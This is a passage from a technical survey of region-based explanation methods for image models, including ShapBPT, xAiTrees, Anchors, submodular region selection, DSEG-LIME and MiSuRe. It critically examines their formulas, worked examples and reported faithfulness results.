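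The evidence on the pixel scores is less encouraging. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports that on convolutional networks, methods that cover parts of the image, such as RISE, compared favourably with integrated gradients in tests of faithfulness. A correction called FORGrad raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. XRAI accepts any attribution map, so developers could use it with a better pixel method. However, the region totals add up to the change in the model's output only if that method satisfies completeness.

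## Choosing the regions while the explanation is computed

LIME, the Shapley methods and SWAG receive their regions before they score anything, and XRAI chooses among regions from segmentations made in advance. If one region covers a piece of the dog's chest that raises the probability of "Labrador" and a piece of the guitar that lowers it equally, the two effects can cancel, and more sampling will not reveal them. Finer segmentation might separate the two effects, but it also produces more regions to score and a longer explanation to read.

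Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) object in *ShapBPT* that LIME never uses its scores to revise a bad segmentation. They instead keep a tree of regions and divide a region further only where the scores justify it. Other methods look for a small group of regions that is enough to produce the output and present the whole group as the explanation.

### Refining a tree of regions

ShapBPT first builds a binary partition tree. Every pixel starts as its own region, and at each step the algorithm merges the two adjoining regions with the smallest distance:

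$$\text{dist}(T_1,T_2)=\text{clr}^2\cdot\text{area}\cdot\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

All three quantities describe the region that the merger would produce. For each colour channel, the algorithm takes the difference between the highest and lowest values in that region, and $\text{clr}^2$ is the sum of the squared differences. Doubling the colour range therefore quadruples the distance, while doubling the perimeter raises it by only 41%. The area factor delays mergers between large regions, which keeps the tree fairly balanced. An image of $n$ pixels takes $n-1$ mergers, and the last one produces the whole image. When Rashid and colleagues left out the colour term on 100 photographs, the best overlap with the objects' outlines fell by 24%. Leaving out the perimeter lowered it by 4%.

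Scoring starts from the whole picture and works down the tree. It uses the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. As before, $u(S)$ is the classifier's output when only $S$ is visible. Let $T$ be a region that the tree divides into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and let $Q$ be the pixels already visible elsewhere. For a pixel $i$ in $T_1$, the recursive formula is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1, T_2\\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{|T|}\big[u(Q\cup T)-u(Q)\big] & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole}\end{cases}$$

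The first line averages two cases, one with the neighbouring branch $T_2$ fully visible and one with it fully hidden. The second line measures how much the output changes when the region appears and divides that change equally among its pixels. A region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Shapley values would also require images in which $T_2$ is partly visible, and the method saves queries by skipping them.

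In the invented example with the dog, the guitar and the background, suppose the tree first separates the dog from a branch that holds the other two. The dog adds 0.45 when the branch is hidden and 0.65 when the branch is visible, so the dog keeps its Shapley value of 0.55. The branch adds 0.10 without the dog and 0.30 with it, so the branch gets 0.20, the sum of the Shapley values of the guitar and the background. Computing these scores takes four outputs instead of eight.

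As with the linear fit, the scores no longer match the Shapley values once three regions interact. The extra term $0.12DGB$ raised each Shapley value by 0.04, but with this tree the dog would gain 0.06 and, once the branch is open, the guitar and the background would gain 0.03 each. A tree that separated the guitar first would give the guitar 0.06 instead. The colours in the photograph determine the tree, so they can affect the scores even when the classifier's responses stay the same.

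### The cost of going deeper

Each split of a region requires the classifier's output for two new images. It also leaves four cases to work out, because each half can appear with the other half visible or hidden. The number of queries for a balanced tree of depth $d$ is therefore

$$a(d)=4\,a(d-1)+2=\tfrac{2}{3}\big(4^d-1\big)$$

with $a(0)=0$, so the cost grows as $O(4^d)$. (Rashid and colleagues print $d-1$ in the exponent, which would make the first split free, but the rate of growth is the same.) A depth of 3 gives 8 regions for 42 queries, a depth of 5 gives 32 regions for 682, and a depth of 6 already needs 2,730. Exact Shapley values for 32 regions would need more than four billion.

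ShapBPT splits only part of the tree. It repeatedly splits the branch with the largest total score until it has used up a fixed budget of queries. In the example, it would split the dog next and might leave the guitar and the background together. This rule can miss a branch whose parts have scores that cancel out, because the branch's total is near zero. The chest and the guitar could then end up in one region.

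The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix uses a second rule, opening the case with the largest weight in the average. These weights halve at every split, so the rule, taken literally, would open the tree level by level regardless of the scores.

The Partition Explainer in SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley explanations, applies the same kind of formula to rectangles. It halves each rectangle along its longer side regardless of the image's content, so it needs many cuts to follow the curve of a dog's back, and each further level takes about four times as much computation. In ShapBPT's tree, one cut can follow the dog's entire outline if its colours differ enough from the surroundings. If the dog lies on a sofa of the same brown, regions may contain parts of both until far down the tree. In both methods, the classifier influences only which branches open, not where the borders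 run.

### Seven experiments with ShapBPT

Rashid and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries. They used insertion and deletion tests and two measures of overlap with outlines drawn by people: the IoU at the best cut-off and the average IoU over all cut-offs.

| Model and task | Images | ShapBPT compared with rectangular splits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 574 | Better on deletion and overlap, slightly worse on insertion |
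| Artificial linear model, ImageNet | 574 | Better at every budget |
| Swin vision transformer, ImageNet | 621 | Better on all four measures |
| YOLO11s, detecting objects in COCO | 274 | Better on most measures |
| Convolutional network, hair colour and glasses | 400 | More precise location |
| Anomaly detector, damaged hazelnuts | 280 | Better, most clearly on the best overlap |
| ViT-Base vision transformer, ImageNet | 593 | Better |

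On average across the experiments, ShapBPT with 100 queries already beat most of the other methods, which included Grad-CAM and LIME. In a separate study with 20 graduate students, its maps were the most popular.

The artificial model returns the fraction of the object's outlined pixels that are visible. Rashid and colleagues call this experiment fully unbiased because the right answer is known. But the model has no interactions between pixels, so every tree gives a region its correct total, and the trees differ only in how well their borders fit the object. The experiment therefore shows that colour borders fit objects better than rectangles do, but not that a real classifier's evidence has the same borders.

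The comparison with LIME is also less informative than it looks, because LIME received one segment for every five queries. A larger budget therefore gave it more segments to score but no more queries per segment. Statistical tests confirmed that the methods differed in every experiment, but they tested whether all the averages were equal, so they provide little evidence about ShapBPT's lead over the runner-up.

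The most direct evidence about the trees is that rectangular splits needed a much larger budget to reach similar scores on the artificial model. For ResNet-50, rectangles did slightly better on insertion, and the trees' advantage lies mainly in the overlap scores, which measure location.

### A tree built from the model

The borders can also come from the classifier. *Reasoning with trees* (Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024), published in a journal in 2026 as *Explaining with Trees*, presents xAiTrees. The framework builds the tree either from edges detected in the photograph or from a pixel attribution map, such as one from integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. In the second case, pixels merge early if they have similar importance in the map, whatever their colours.

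xAiTrees then hides every sufficiently large region in the tree and records the effect on the output. These effects form a landscape over the tree, with a peak wherever a region matters more than the regions directly above and below it. The framework measures each peak's persistence, which is roughly how far it rises above the point where it joins a higher peak. Finally, it adds up the persistence along the path from the whole image down to each small region. Rodrigues and colleagues give the example of a dog photographed with its owner. Eyes may score high in general, but the dog's eyes also inherit the importance of the dog's face, so they end up above the owner's.

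In tests on pictures of cats and dogs, hiding the top regions from a guided-backpropagation tree changed the predicted class for 63% of images on the VGG-16 network and 55% on ResNet-18. The figures were 51% and 41% for an edge-based tree with the same settings, and 7% on both networks for LIME. The guided-backpropagation tree also did better than LIME when only the selected regions stayed visible, with the class changing for 4% and 18% of images, compared with 16% and 30% for LIME.

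Much of the lead over LIME and the other existing methods may come from hiding larger areas. Rodrigues and colleagues also measured the effect on the output per hidden pixel. On VGG-16, simple occlusion with a patch had about five times as much effect per pixel as the tree that changed the most classes. A different version of the model-based tree did slightly better than occlusion on this measure, but its results varied widely between images.

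Regions that suit the model can be hard for people to interpret. In a further experiment, Rodrigues and colleagues planted biases in the training data and had 34 volunteers look for them. One network had learned cats only from pictures of cats on cushions. With an edge-based tree, 47% of the volunteers noticed that the network was focusing on something other than the animal, compared with none using the corresponding tree from integrated gradients. For a network that had seen cats only together with people, the figure was 58% with both trees.

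### Searching for a small sufficient set

A score for every region answers a different question from "what is enough to get this label?" Anchors, which LIME's developers introduced in 2018, answers the second question with a rule. For an image, the rule is a set $A$ of superpixels such that the classifier almost always keeps its label while they stay in place:

$$\Pr\big[f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z\text{ keeps the superpixels in }A\big]\ \ge\ \tau$$

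Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is an altered copy in which the other superpixels vary at random, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95. The search starts with an empty set and adds superpixels one at a time, keeping several promising sets at each stage. It draws more altered copies when the copies drawn so far don't show which set is better. Among the sets that reach the threshold, it selects the one that applies to the most altered copies, usually the one with the fewest superpixels.

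The rule covers many combinations of hidden regions, so it is more informative than a single successful test with everything else masked. It still depends on what replaces the other superpixels. Anchors originally replaced them with parts of other photographs, so its guarantee applies to these composites and may not extend to ordinary pictures of dogs. Anchors also uses a fixed segmentation, so it can combine superpixels but cannot correct their borders.

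Extremal perturbations, a method from 2019, needs no segmentation. It fixes an area $a$, say 10% of the image, and looks for the smooth mask $m$ of that size that keeps the class score $f_c$ as high as possible:

$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\,:\,\text{area}(m)=a} f_c(m\otimes x)$$

The operation $m\otimes x$ leaves the image sharp inside the mask and blurs it outside. The method repeats the search with several mask areas and takes the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level. It uses gradients to adjust the mask, so it requires access to the network. The smoothness requirement prevents the mask from breaking up into scattered pixels that happen to raise the score, but it also rules out thin or intricate shapes.

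### Submodular selection

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, treat the explanation as the choice of at most $k$ regions from the set $V$ of all regions. They look for the set $S$ with the highest value of

$$F(S)=s_{\text{conf}}+s_{\text{eff}}+s_{\text{cons}}+s_{\text{colla}}$$

The last two terms correspond to sufficiency and necessity. A network $\varphi$ turns an image into a list of features, and $t$ is the target, either the features of the full photograph or the classifier's weights for a class:

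$$s_{\text{cons}}=\cos\big(\varphi(S),t\big),\qquad s_{\text{colla}}=1-\cos\big(\varphi(V\setminus S),t\big)$$

The consistency score $s_{\text{cons}}$ is high if the selected regions alone resemble the target. The collaboration score $s_{\text{colla}}$ is high if the rest of the image no longer resembles the target. The collaboration score helps early in the search, when a region may be necessary but have no effect by itself. For example, the head alone may have no effect if the classifier also needs the body.

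The other two terms are less closely tied to the target:

$$s_{\text{conf}}=1-\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)},\qquad s_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{s\in S}\ \min_{s'\in S,\ s'\ne s}\text{dist}\big(\varphi(s),\varphi(s')\big)$$

The confidence score $s_{\text{conf}}$ comes from a network trained to output the amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. The score is low for images unlike the training data. The effectiveness score $s_{\text{eff}}$ sums the distance from each region to the most similar other region in the set, which discourages near-duplicates.

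The search is greedy, so at each step it adds the region that raises $F$ most. Greedy searches can perform badly, but they reach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value if $F$ meets two conditions. Adding a region must never lower $F$, and $F$ must be submodular, which means that a region adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it.

Chen and colleagues prove both conditions only by assuming that each added region contributes to the explanation, which may not hold. For example, two regions at distance 1 give an $s_{\text{eff}}$ of 2, but adding an exact copy of one lowers it to 1, because the copies are at distance 0 from each other. Classifiers can also violate diminishing returns. In the invented example, the background adds nothing to an empty image but adds 0.20 once the dog is visible. The 63% guarantee therefore holds only when both conditions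 do, and it concerns the value of $F$ rather than the faithfulness of the explanation.

Chen and colleagues form regions by cutting the image into square patches, ranking the patches with an existing saliency map and grouping patches of similar rank. A region can therefore include patches from opposite corners of the image. The table shows results on faces (Celeb-A) and birds (CUB-200-2011). Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. HSIC-Attribution, the strongest earlier method they tested, masks the image at random and measures how strongly the output depends on which parts remain visible.

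| Method | Faces, deletion | Faces, insertion | Birds, deletion | Birds, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.115 | 0.569 | 0.065 | 0.684 |
| Selection, starting from HSIC | 0.105 | 0.575 | 0.061 | 0.726 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.081 | 0.722 |
| Selection, starting from Grad-CAM | 0.155 | 0.493 | 0.073 | 0.723 |
| Selection, plain 7 × 7 patches | 0.149 | 0.564 | 0.106 | 0.690 |
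| Selection, plain 10 × 10 patches | 0.137 | 0.546 | 0.102 | 0.616 |

Selection improved every map it started from, including LIME's. Without a starting map, it did worse than HSIC-Attribution alone in seven of the eight comparisons. The search is therefore good for refining an existing explanation but not for replacing one. Some gain is to be expected because the consistency and collaboration scores measure nearly the same behaviour as the insertion and deletion tests.

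On faces, most of the performance came from the effectiveness score, even though it ignores the target. It reached 0.562 on insertion by itself, compared with 0.229 for the consistency score alone. On birds, consistency was the best single term for insertion. Chen and colleagues present the four terms as complementary, and the full sum scored best on both datasets. However, the effectiveness score only spreads the selection over dissimilar regions, so it does not directly show why the classifier gave its answer.

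Chen and colleagues also used the search on 400 misclassified birds, looking for regions that raised the probability of the correct species. Starting from HSIC's map, the highest probability found averaged 0.451, compared with 0.249 for HSIC itself. Plain 10 × 10 patches reached 0.524, so a map that helps with correct answers can hinder the search when the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe the regions left out as the cause of the error, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that blacking out those regions would have favoured the correct species. A search through thousands of masked images may also find one that raises the probability because of the black fill.

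### The same search for object detectors

An object detector returns boxes as well as labels, so an explanation has to account for both. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, adapted the greedy search to two detectors that accept text, Grounding DINO and Florence-2. Their method cuts the image into 100 superpixels with SLICO, a variant of SLIC, and scores the selected regions with only two terms. Both terms rate each box the detector proposes by its IoU with the target box times its confidence in the target class. The clue score is the highest rating when only the selected regions are visible, and the collaboration score is one minus the highest rating when those regions are hidden.

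Experiments with each term alone show how far sufficiency and necessity can diverge. These are the results for Grounding DINO on COCO:

| Terms used | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clue only | 0.537 | 0.080 |
| Collaboration only | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0.546 | 0.038 |

Searching only for regions sufficient for a detection gave a mediocre deletion score, and searching only for regions whose removal weakens the detection gave a poor insertion score. Combining the two criteria worked without sacrificing either score. D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors and the strongest competing method, scored 0.441 on insertion and 0.040 on deletion.

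On COCO, Grounding DINO's gains over D-RISE were 23.7% on the insertion test and 6.7% on the deletion test, while Florence-2's were 3.8% on insertion and 50.7% on deletion. The abstract reports the 23.7% and 50.7% figures as "faithfulness gains", although they come from different tests. Florence-2 outputs no confidence values, so the search could use only the position of its boxes.

Ranking all 100 regions requires testing 5,050 candidate sets. Each set needs one image with it visible and one with it hidden, so the detector runs about 10,000 times. The finished map reliably shows the order in which regions were selected, but the differences between its colour values don't show how much each region contributed. Each region's value is the previous region's value minus the size of the change in the objective, so a region that adds a lot falls further below its predecessor than one that adds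 nothing.

### Requiring one connected region

The selected superpixels may be scattered over the whole image. Halmazňa (2026), in *Vysvětlitelnost modelů pro zpracování obrazu pomocí lokální selekce vlastností*, a Czech bachelor's thesis, allows only connected regions. The method turns the image into a graph that links every superpixel to its neighbours, and looks for a connected group $R$ of at most $m$ superpixels that maximises

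$$S(R)=f_c(I)-f_c(I_R),\qquad f_c=\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $I_R$ is the same photograph with $R$ hidden, and $p_c$ is the probability of the class. The logarithm keeps small changes visible when the classifier is almost certain. Because the objective measures the effect of hiding the region, optimizing it selects a region that is close to necessary rather than one that is sufficient.

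The search starts from a promising superpixel and grows outwards. A greedy version may never get from one eye to the other if the forehead between them is unimportant. Other versions therefore complete many regions at random and spend more queries on the directions that lead to high scores. Halmazňa does not assume submodularity, so none of these versions has a guarantee like the 63% one. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the method had the highest insertion score among methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

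Halmazňa argues for connected regions with the example of a tumour, which is a continuous mass of cells. But even when a tumour is continuous, a classifier may rely on separate signs at opposite edges of the tissue. A connected region that covers both signs must also include the tissue between them, and a reader can't tell that tissue from the evidence.

### Several sets can each suffice

A search for a small sufficient set normally returns one answer, though there may be many. Suppose a classifier labels an image "Labrador" whenever at least three of six patches of fur are visible. Twenty sets of three patches then suffice, and for each of them the other three patches also suffice. No single patch is necessary. Small differences in the scores, or the order in which the software tests the candidates, determine which set the user sees. If the user sees the three patches on the left, they may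 conclude that the right side of the dog played no part.

The results on birds suggest that such near-ties are common. Selection grouped the patches differently when it started from the maps of Grad-CAM, RISE and HSIC-Attribution, but the insertion scores were almost the same, at 0.723, 0.725 and 0.726. A good score therefore gives little reason to think that no other selection would score as well.

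This matters most when one of the sets is a cue that the classifier shouldn't use. Suppose the dog's head is enough for "Labrador", and so is a breeder's watermark in the corner. If the search returns the head, the explanation correctly identifies a sufficient region, but a developer who sees it may approve a classifier that would also output "Labrador" from the watermark without the head. Hiding the head and running the classifier again would expose the problem, because the label would stay the same. The collaboration score includes this check in the search, but it then gives a higher score to a larger set that includes both the head and the watermark.

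Showing several sets is the more direct remedy. Halmazňa's method removes each region it finds from the graph and searches again, so the next region cannot overlap with it. But the earlier region stays visible in the photograph. With the head still visible, hiding the watermark barely changes the output, so the search is unlikely to select it. Keeping the earlier regions hidden during each new search would make such duplicate evidence much easier to find.

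## When regions, objects and the model's evidence do not match

A region's outline, an object's border and the evidence a model uses can differ in three ways. A region can miss the object's border, for example when a superpixel joins a brown ear to a brown sofa. The model can rely on something other than the object, such as the background, a texture or a watermark. Its internal features also may not correspond to any region, as when a feature responds to the sepia tone that makes a photograph "retro". A better segmenter corrects only the first mismatch, and its neat outlines can make the other two harder to notice.

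A score for how much an attribution map overlaps an object does not show whether the map matches the model's evidence. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) compares object outlines from three collections with attribution maps for Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text. Every method had an average intersection over union (IoU) between 0.20 and 0.30. The paper concludes that the maps mark causally relevant evidence, which need not fill the whole object. That may be right, but inaccurate maps would also overlap poorly with objects.

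### The cut alone changes the scores

In the invented example of the dog, the guitar and the background, the score for "Labrador" was $0.05 + 0.45D + 0.10G + 0.20DB$. Suppose a segmenter now splits the dog into a front half and a back half, and either half has the same effect on the classifier as the whole dog. The classifier is unchanged, but the scores are different:

| Region | Shapley value, whole dog | Shapley value, split dog | Drop when hidden alone, whole dog | Drop when hidden alone, split dog |
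|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.55 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Front half | – | 0.258 | – | 0 |
| Back half | – | 0.258 | – | 0 |
| Guitar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Background | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The half that appears first gets the full 0.45, so each half gets 0.225 on average. The bonus of 0.20 needs the background and at least one half. The background appears before both halves in a third of the orders. In the rest it completes the combination, so it gets two thirds of the bonus, or 0.133. Each half gets a sixth of the bonus, or 0.033.

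Splitting the guitar into two regions has raised the background's Shapley value by a third, although neither the background's pixels nor the classifier changed. The background used to tie with the guitar and now ranks above it. Hiding one region at a time gives a worse result. The background ranks first and both halves of the guitar score zero, because hiding one half doesn't change the classifier's output while the other is visible.

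Cutting the dog into more pieces increases the effect. If the segmenter cut it into ten pieces and any one of them were enough, the background would get 0.182 and each piece only 0.047, so the guitar would also outrank every piece. If the classifier needs all the pieces, the scores move in the opposite direction. With two necessary halves, each half gets 0.292 and the background drops to 0.067.

LIME's scores also change. An unweighted linear fit to all 16 images gives each half 0.275 and the background 0.15, so it no longer agrees with the Shapley values. ShapBPT would keep the dog's total at 0.55 and the background at 0.10, provided its tree first separates the whole dog from everything else. In other cases, a ranking of regions is only meaningful together with the segmentation that produced it.

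### Do object-shaped regions explain better?

A segmenter that keeps the dog in one piece avoids this problem. DSEG-LIME, the version of LIME that uses SAM's object masks, lets researchers test whether keeping objects whole improves explanations. Knab and colleagues compared SAM with four older segmenters on 100 selected images, using the EfficientNetB4 classifier. They adjusted the older segmenters to produce about as many regions as SAM, and ran LIME with 256 masked copies of each image. Each explanation contained at most three regions, all scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

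The table shows the results with ordinary LIME. The first three rows count images out of 100, and higher is better.

| Measure | SAM | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed when the explanation was removed | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| Prediction kept when only the explanation remained | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| The same, with an altered background | 63 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 24 |
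| Share of the image covered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

SAM did much better when the explanation was removed, but watershed did slightly better when only the explanation remained. The second result depends heavily on what fills the rest of the image. With an altered background, watershed kept the prediction for only 24 images, compared with 63 for SAM.

SAM's explanations also cover more of the image, and removing a larger area is more likely to change a prediction. This may explain part of SAM's lead, but two further experiments suggest it isn't the main reason. In one, Knab and colleagues replaced SAM with SAM 2 on 50 of the images. SAM 2's explanations covered 16% of the image, compared with 15% for SLIC, but removing the areas they covered changed the prediction in 34 cases, compared with 21 for SLIC.

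In the other experiment, they split the most important SAM regions into their parts and scored the parts. On the full set of 100 images, coverage fell only from 0.17 to 0.16, but the number of changed predictions fell from 72 to 45, close to SLIC's 39. When only the explanation remained, the prediction stayed the same for 63 images, fewer than with SLIC. SAM's lead therefore seems to come mostly from removing whole objects. If an explanation includes only part of a dog, the rest of the dog remains after removal and may be enough for the same prediction, as in the split example.

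SAM's lead varies between classifiers. On ResNet-101, removing the explanation changed 56 predictions with SAM and at most 40 with the other segmenters. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it changed 67 with SAM and 64 with SLIC. One measure also favoured two of the older segmenters, SLIC and watershed. When Knab and colleagues removed regions in order of importance until the class changed, SAM with ordinary LIME scored 1.12, while SLIC scored 0.81 and watershed 0.79 (lower is better). With three other versions of LIME, SAM scored between 0.44 and 0.50. Knab and colleagues don't explain this difference.

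They also tested the explanations on a second classifier, EfficientNetB3. Removing the SAM regions changed its prediction for 69 images, compared with 39 to 49 for the other segmenters' regions. They count this in DSEG-LIME's favour, but regions that work equally well for another classifier may simply contain the object. The result is therefore weak evidence of what EfficientNetB4 in particular relied on.

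How regions are scored can matter as much as how they are drawn. Explain Any Concept also uses SAM's masks but scores them with estimated Shapley values. In Knab and colleagues' own comparison on 50 images with a ResNet, removing the regions it highlighted changed 38 predictions, against 27 for DSEG-LIME, although those regions covered a smaller fraction of the image (0.11 against 0.25). Each explanation took 327 seconds, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME.

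### Evidence that cuts across objects

SAM's masks divide a picture into things people would pick out. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that any segmentation framework introduces this kind of human bias, which helps readers but may make the explanation less faithful to the model. If a classifier responds to fur texture wherever it occurs, a mask around the dog gets a single score that covers the fur, eyes, collar and body shape together.

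Knab and colleagues give an example of this with a photograph of a cross between a horse and a zebra. EfficientNetB4 has a class for each parent but none for the cross, and its highest probability was 0.17, for "zebra". DSEG-LIME marked the whole animal, which is the correct location but does not show why the model chose "zebra" over "sorrel", the class for the horse. After the researchers split the region into parts, the explanation highlighted areas with zebra-like stripes. Splitting helps only if SAM has found suitable parts. In a photograph of a banana, it found none, so the finer explanation was identical to the first.

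SAM can also fail to separate the object from its surroundings. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the whole image as one region, so LIME had no separate regions to rank. SLIC divided the same photograph into regions that LIME could rank. Knab and colleagues expect similar problems wherever identifying the meaningful parts of an image takes specialist knowledge.

Segmenting images by the model's own attributions instead of by image edges had mixed results in tests by Rodrigues and colleagues, though they write that it generally gives more faithful explanations. On VGG-16, hiding the selected regions changed the class for 43% of cat and dog pictures with trees built from integrated gradients, compared with 31% for trees built from image edges (higher is better). On ResNet-18, the edge-based trees did slightly better, with 35% against 32%. When only the selected regions stayed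 visible on ResNet-18, the class changed for 42% of images with the integrated-gradients trees and 23% with the edge-based ones (lower is better). Guided backpropagation gave the clear gains, so the choice of attribution map matters more than whether the borders come from the model or the image.

### When the model relies on something else

In a well-known example of a misleading background, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or another light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. When it mislabelled a husky as a wolf, LIME marked the snow and left out the dog. An exact outline of the husky would have segmented the animal more accurately, but it would have been a worse explanation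 because it would have left out the snow that led to the prediction.

The snow was easy to find because it filled regions of its own. Object segmenters also make background cues easy to find when they give the background its own mask. In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, the image-and-text model CLIP labelled a photograph "land mammal", and DSEG-LIME marked both a deer and the mountain behind it. A cue that overlaps the animal is harder to isolate. In one test with a planted bias, Rodrigues and colleagues trained a network on dogs that all appeared with grids. Every volunteer said that Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted the animal. With an edge-based tree, 59% noticed that the network was focusing on something else, and 47% named the grid.

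The gap between noticing a wrong focus and identifying it was larger for the network trained on cats on cushions. With the same kind of tree, 47% noticed a wrong focus, but only 19% identified the cushions. A marked region shows where the evidence is but not which property of the region matters. Snow, for instance, is white, smooth and usually at the bottom of the picture, and hiding it removes all three properties at once.

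When researchers plant a cue, they know roughly what the network could have learned. With ordinary mistakes, they may prefer the explanation that makes the mistake look reasonable. Rodrigues and colleagues used a photograph of a cat that a network had labelled "dishwasher". Their method marked the sink and then, at its most selective setting, the cat's dish, while LIME also marked the cat. They call LIME's answer a mistake, but the pictures alone can't rule out that the cat contributed to the output.

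### Explaining segmentation models

When a segmentation model outlines a liver, the outline is only the model's answer, though a user might mistake it for an explanation. The evidence behind that answer may include neighbouring organs and may leave out most of the liver.

Seg-Grad-CAM adapts Grad-CAM to this task. It adds up the class scores of all pixels in a chosen area $M$ and uses the gradient of that sum instead of that of a single class score. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) points out that this loses the location of $M$, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. If $M$ covers only the right-hand bird of two, a feature map that responds to birds gets the same weight everywhere, so the heatmap also highlights the left-hand bird.

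Their method, Seg-XRes-CAM, keeps the gradient's position:

$$L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{Up}\Big[\text{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y_{ij}}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]\odot A^k\Big)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the class score at pixel $(i,j)$ and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. "Pool" summarises the gradient in small windows, and "Up" stretches the result back to the size of the feature map $A^k$. The method reduces to Seg-Grad-CAM when it averages over a window as large as the map, while a window of one cell keeps all the detail.

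Hasany and colleagues compared a few sample images by eye and found that the new maps stayed closer to the chosen area and looked more like those from RISE. This is weak evidence of faithfulness. The researchers also report that the marked pixels were often too few to produce the segmentation on their own.

A year later, *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation* (Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, 2024) searched directly for a sufficient region. MiSuRe starts with the segmented object, blacks out everything else and runs the model again. It compares the new segmentation with the original by the Dice score, which is twice the area the two share divided by the sum of their areas. If the score is below 0.9, MiSuRe widens the visible area by a few pixels and repeats. A second stage then shrinks the visible area by adjusting a mask to be small and smooth while keeping the Dice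 score high.

The table compares the size of the remaining area with the size of the object:

| Images | Model | Visible area divided by object area | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing items arranged in triangles | U-Net | 0.63 | 0.965 |
| COCO photographs | DeepLabV3 | 0.22 | 0.810 |
| Abdominal CT scans | U-Net | 11.43 | 0.797 |
| Abdominal CT scans | TransUNet | 12.61 | 0.775 |

On photographs, about a fifth of the object's area was enough for the model, and the marked pixels lay mostly along the object's outline. For one train, the map marked almost nothing but the boundary. On CT scans, the model needed an area more than eleven times as large as the organ, most of it outside the organ. Hasany and colleagues hypothesize that organs require more context because they resemble the tissue around them.

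These ratios partly depend on the method's settings. With a coarser mask of 56 × 56 cells, the visible area on COCO was about twice the object's area instead of a fifth. On the CT scans, the ratio stayed above 4.5 at every setting tested, so the finding that CT models need surrounding tissue is better supported than the finding that photograph models need only outlines. Small objects needed relatively more context, so tiny slices of an organ may also raise the CT average. Three of the four rows had Dice scores below the 0.9 that MiSuRe's first stage required, so the shrunken regions are not fully sufficient by the method's own standard.

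The search also favours evidence near the object, because it grows outwards from there. To include a distant landmark, the first stage has to add everything in between, although the second stage can remove some of it. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) looks for influential parts of the surroundings and separates those that improve the segmentation of a chosen area from those that worsen it. Its method beat MiSuRe and Seg-Grad-CAM on attribution scores in most cases.

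Evidence outside the object also appears in few-shot models, which learn to segment a new kind of object from a few outlined examples. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) traces each prediction back to the matching pixels in the examples. Some matches fall on the background, and a user can then replace the example. The method marks these matches as negative because they lie outside the object, so a negative sign doesn't show that they harmed the segmentation.

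In a benchmark for such explanations, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, treat influence from outside the object as a fault. They take the average probability $s$ of the class inside the object's human-drawn mask. Then they hide the 20% of pixels inside the mask that an attribution map ranks highest, and separately the top 20% outside it:

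$$\text{TDD}=\frac{s-s_{\text{in}}}{s},\qquad \text{ODD}=\frac{s-s_{\text{out}}}{s},\qquad \text{leakage}=\frac{|\text{ODD}|}{|\text{TDD}|}$$

Here $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the probabilities after hiding the pixels inside and outside. A good map should have a high target drop (TDD) and a low off-target drop (ODD).

The penalty is hard to defend when the surroundings matter. ODD measures how much the model depends on the hidden pixels, so a map that correctly ranks the important context first scores worse than one that ranks it at random. On CT scans like those in the MiSuRe experiments, the benchmark would favour maps that miss the relevant tissue. The benchmark also scores a rise in probability the same as a fall. For Seg-XRes-CAM with DeepLabV3 on one dataset, the absolute off-target drop averaged about 2.57. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so hiding the background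 must have raised it sharply in some images.

Within these limits, the benchmark shows a trade-off that isn't visible in the heatmaps. Sakib and colleagues tested three segmentation models on two collections of photographs. Masking squares of a grid and measuring the effect gave the highest target drops, while Seg-XRes-CAM was faster and changed less when they altered the image slightly. The grid method has an advantage here, because it finds important squares in much the same way as the benchmark tests them. Their own method combines the gradient map $A_g$ with the grid map $A_r$:

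$$A=\alpha A_g\odot(1+\beta A_r)+(1-\alpha)A_r$$

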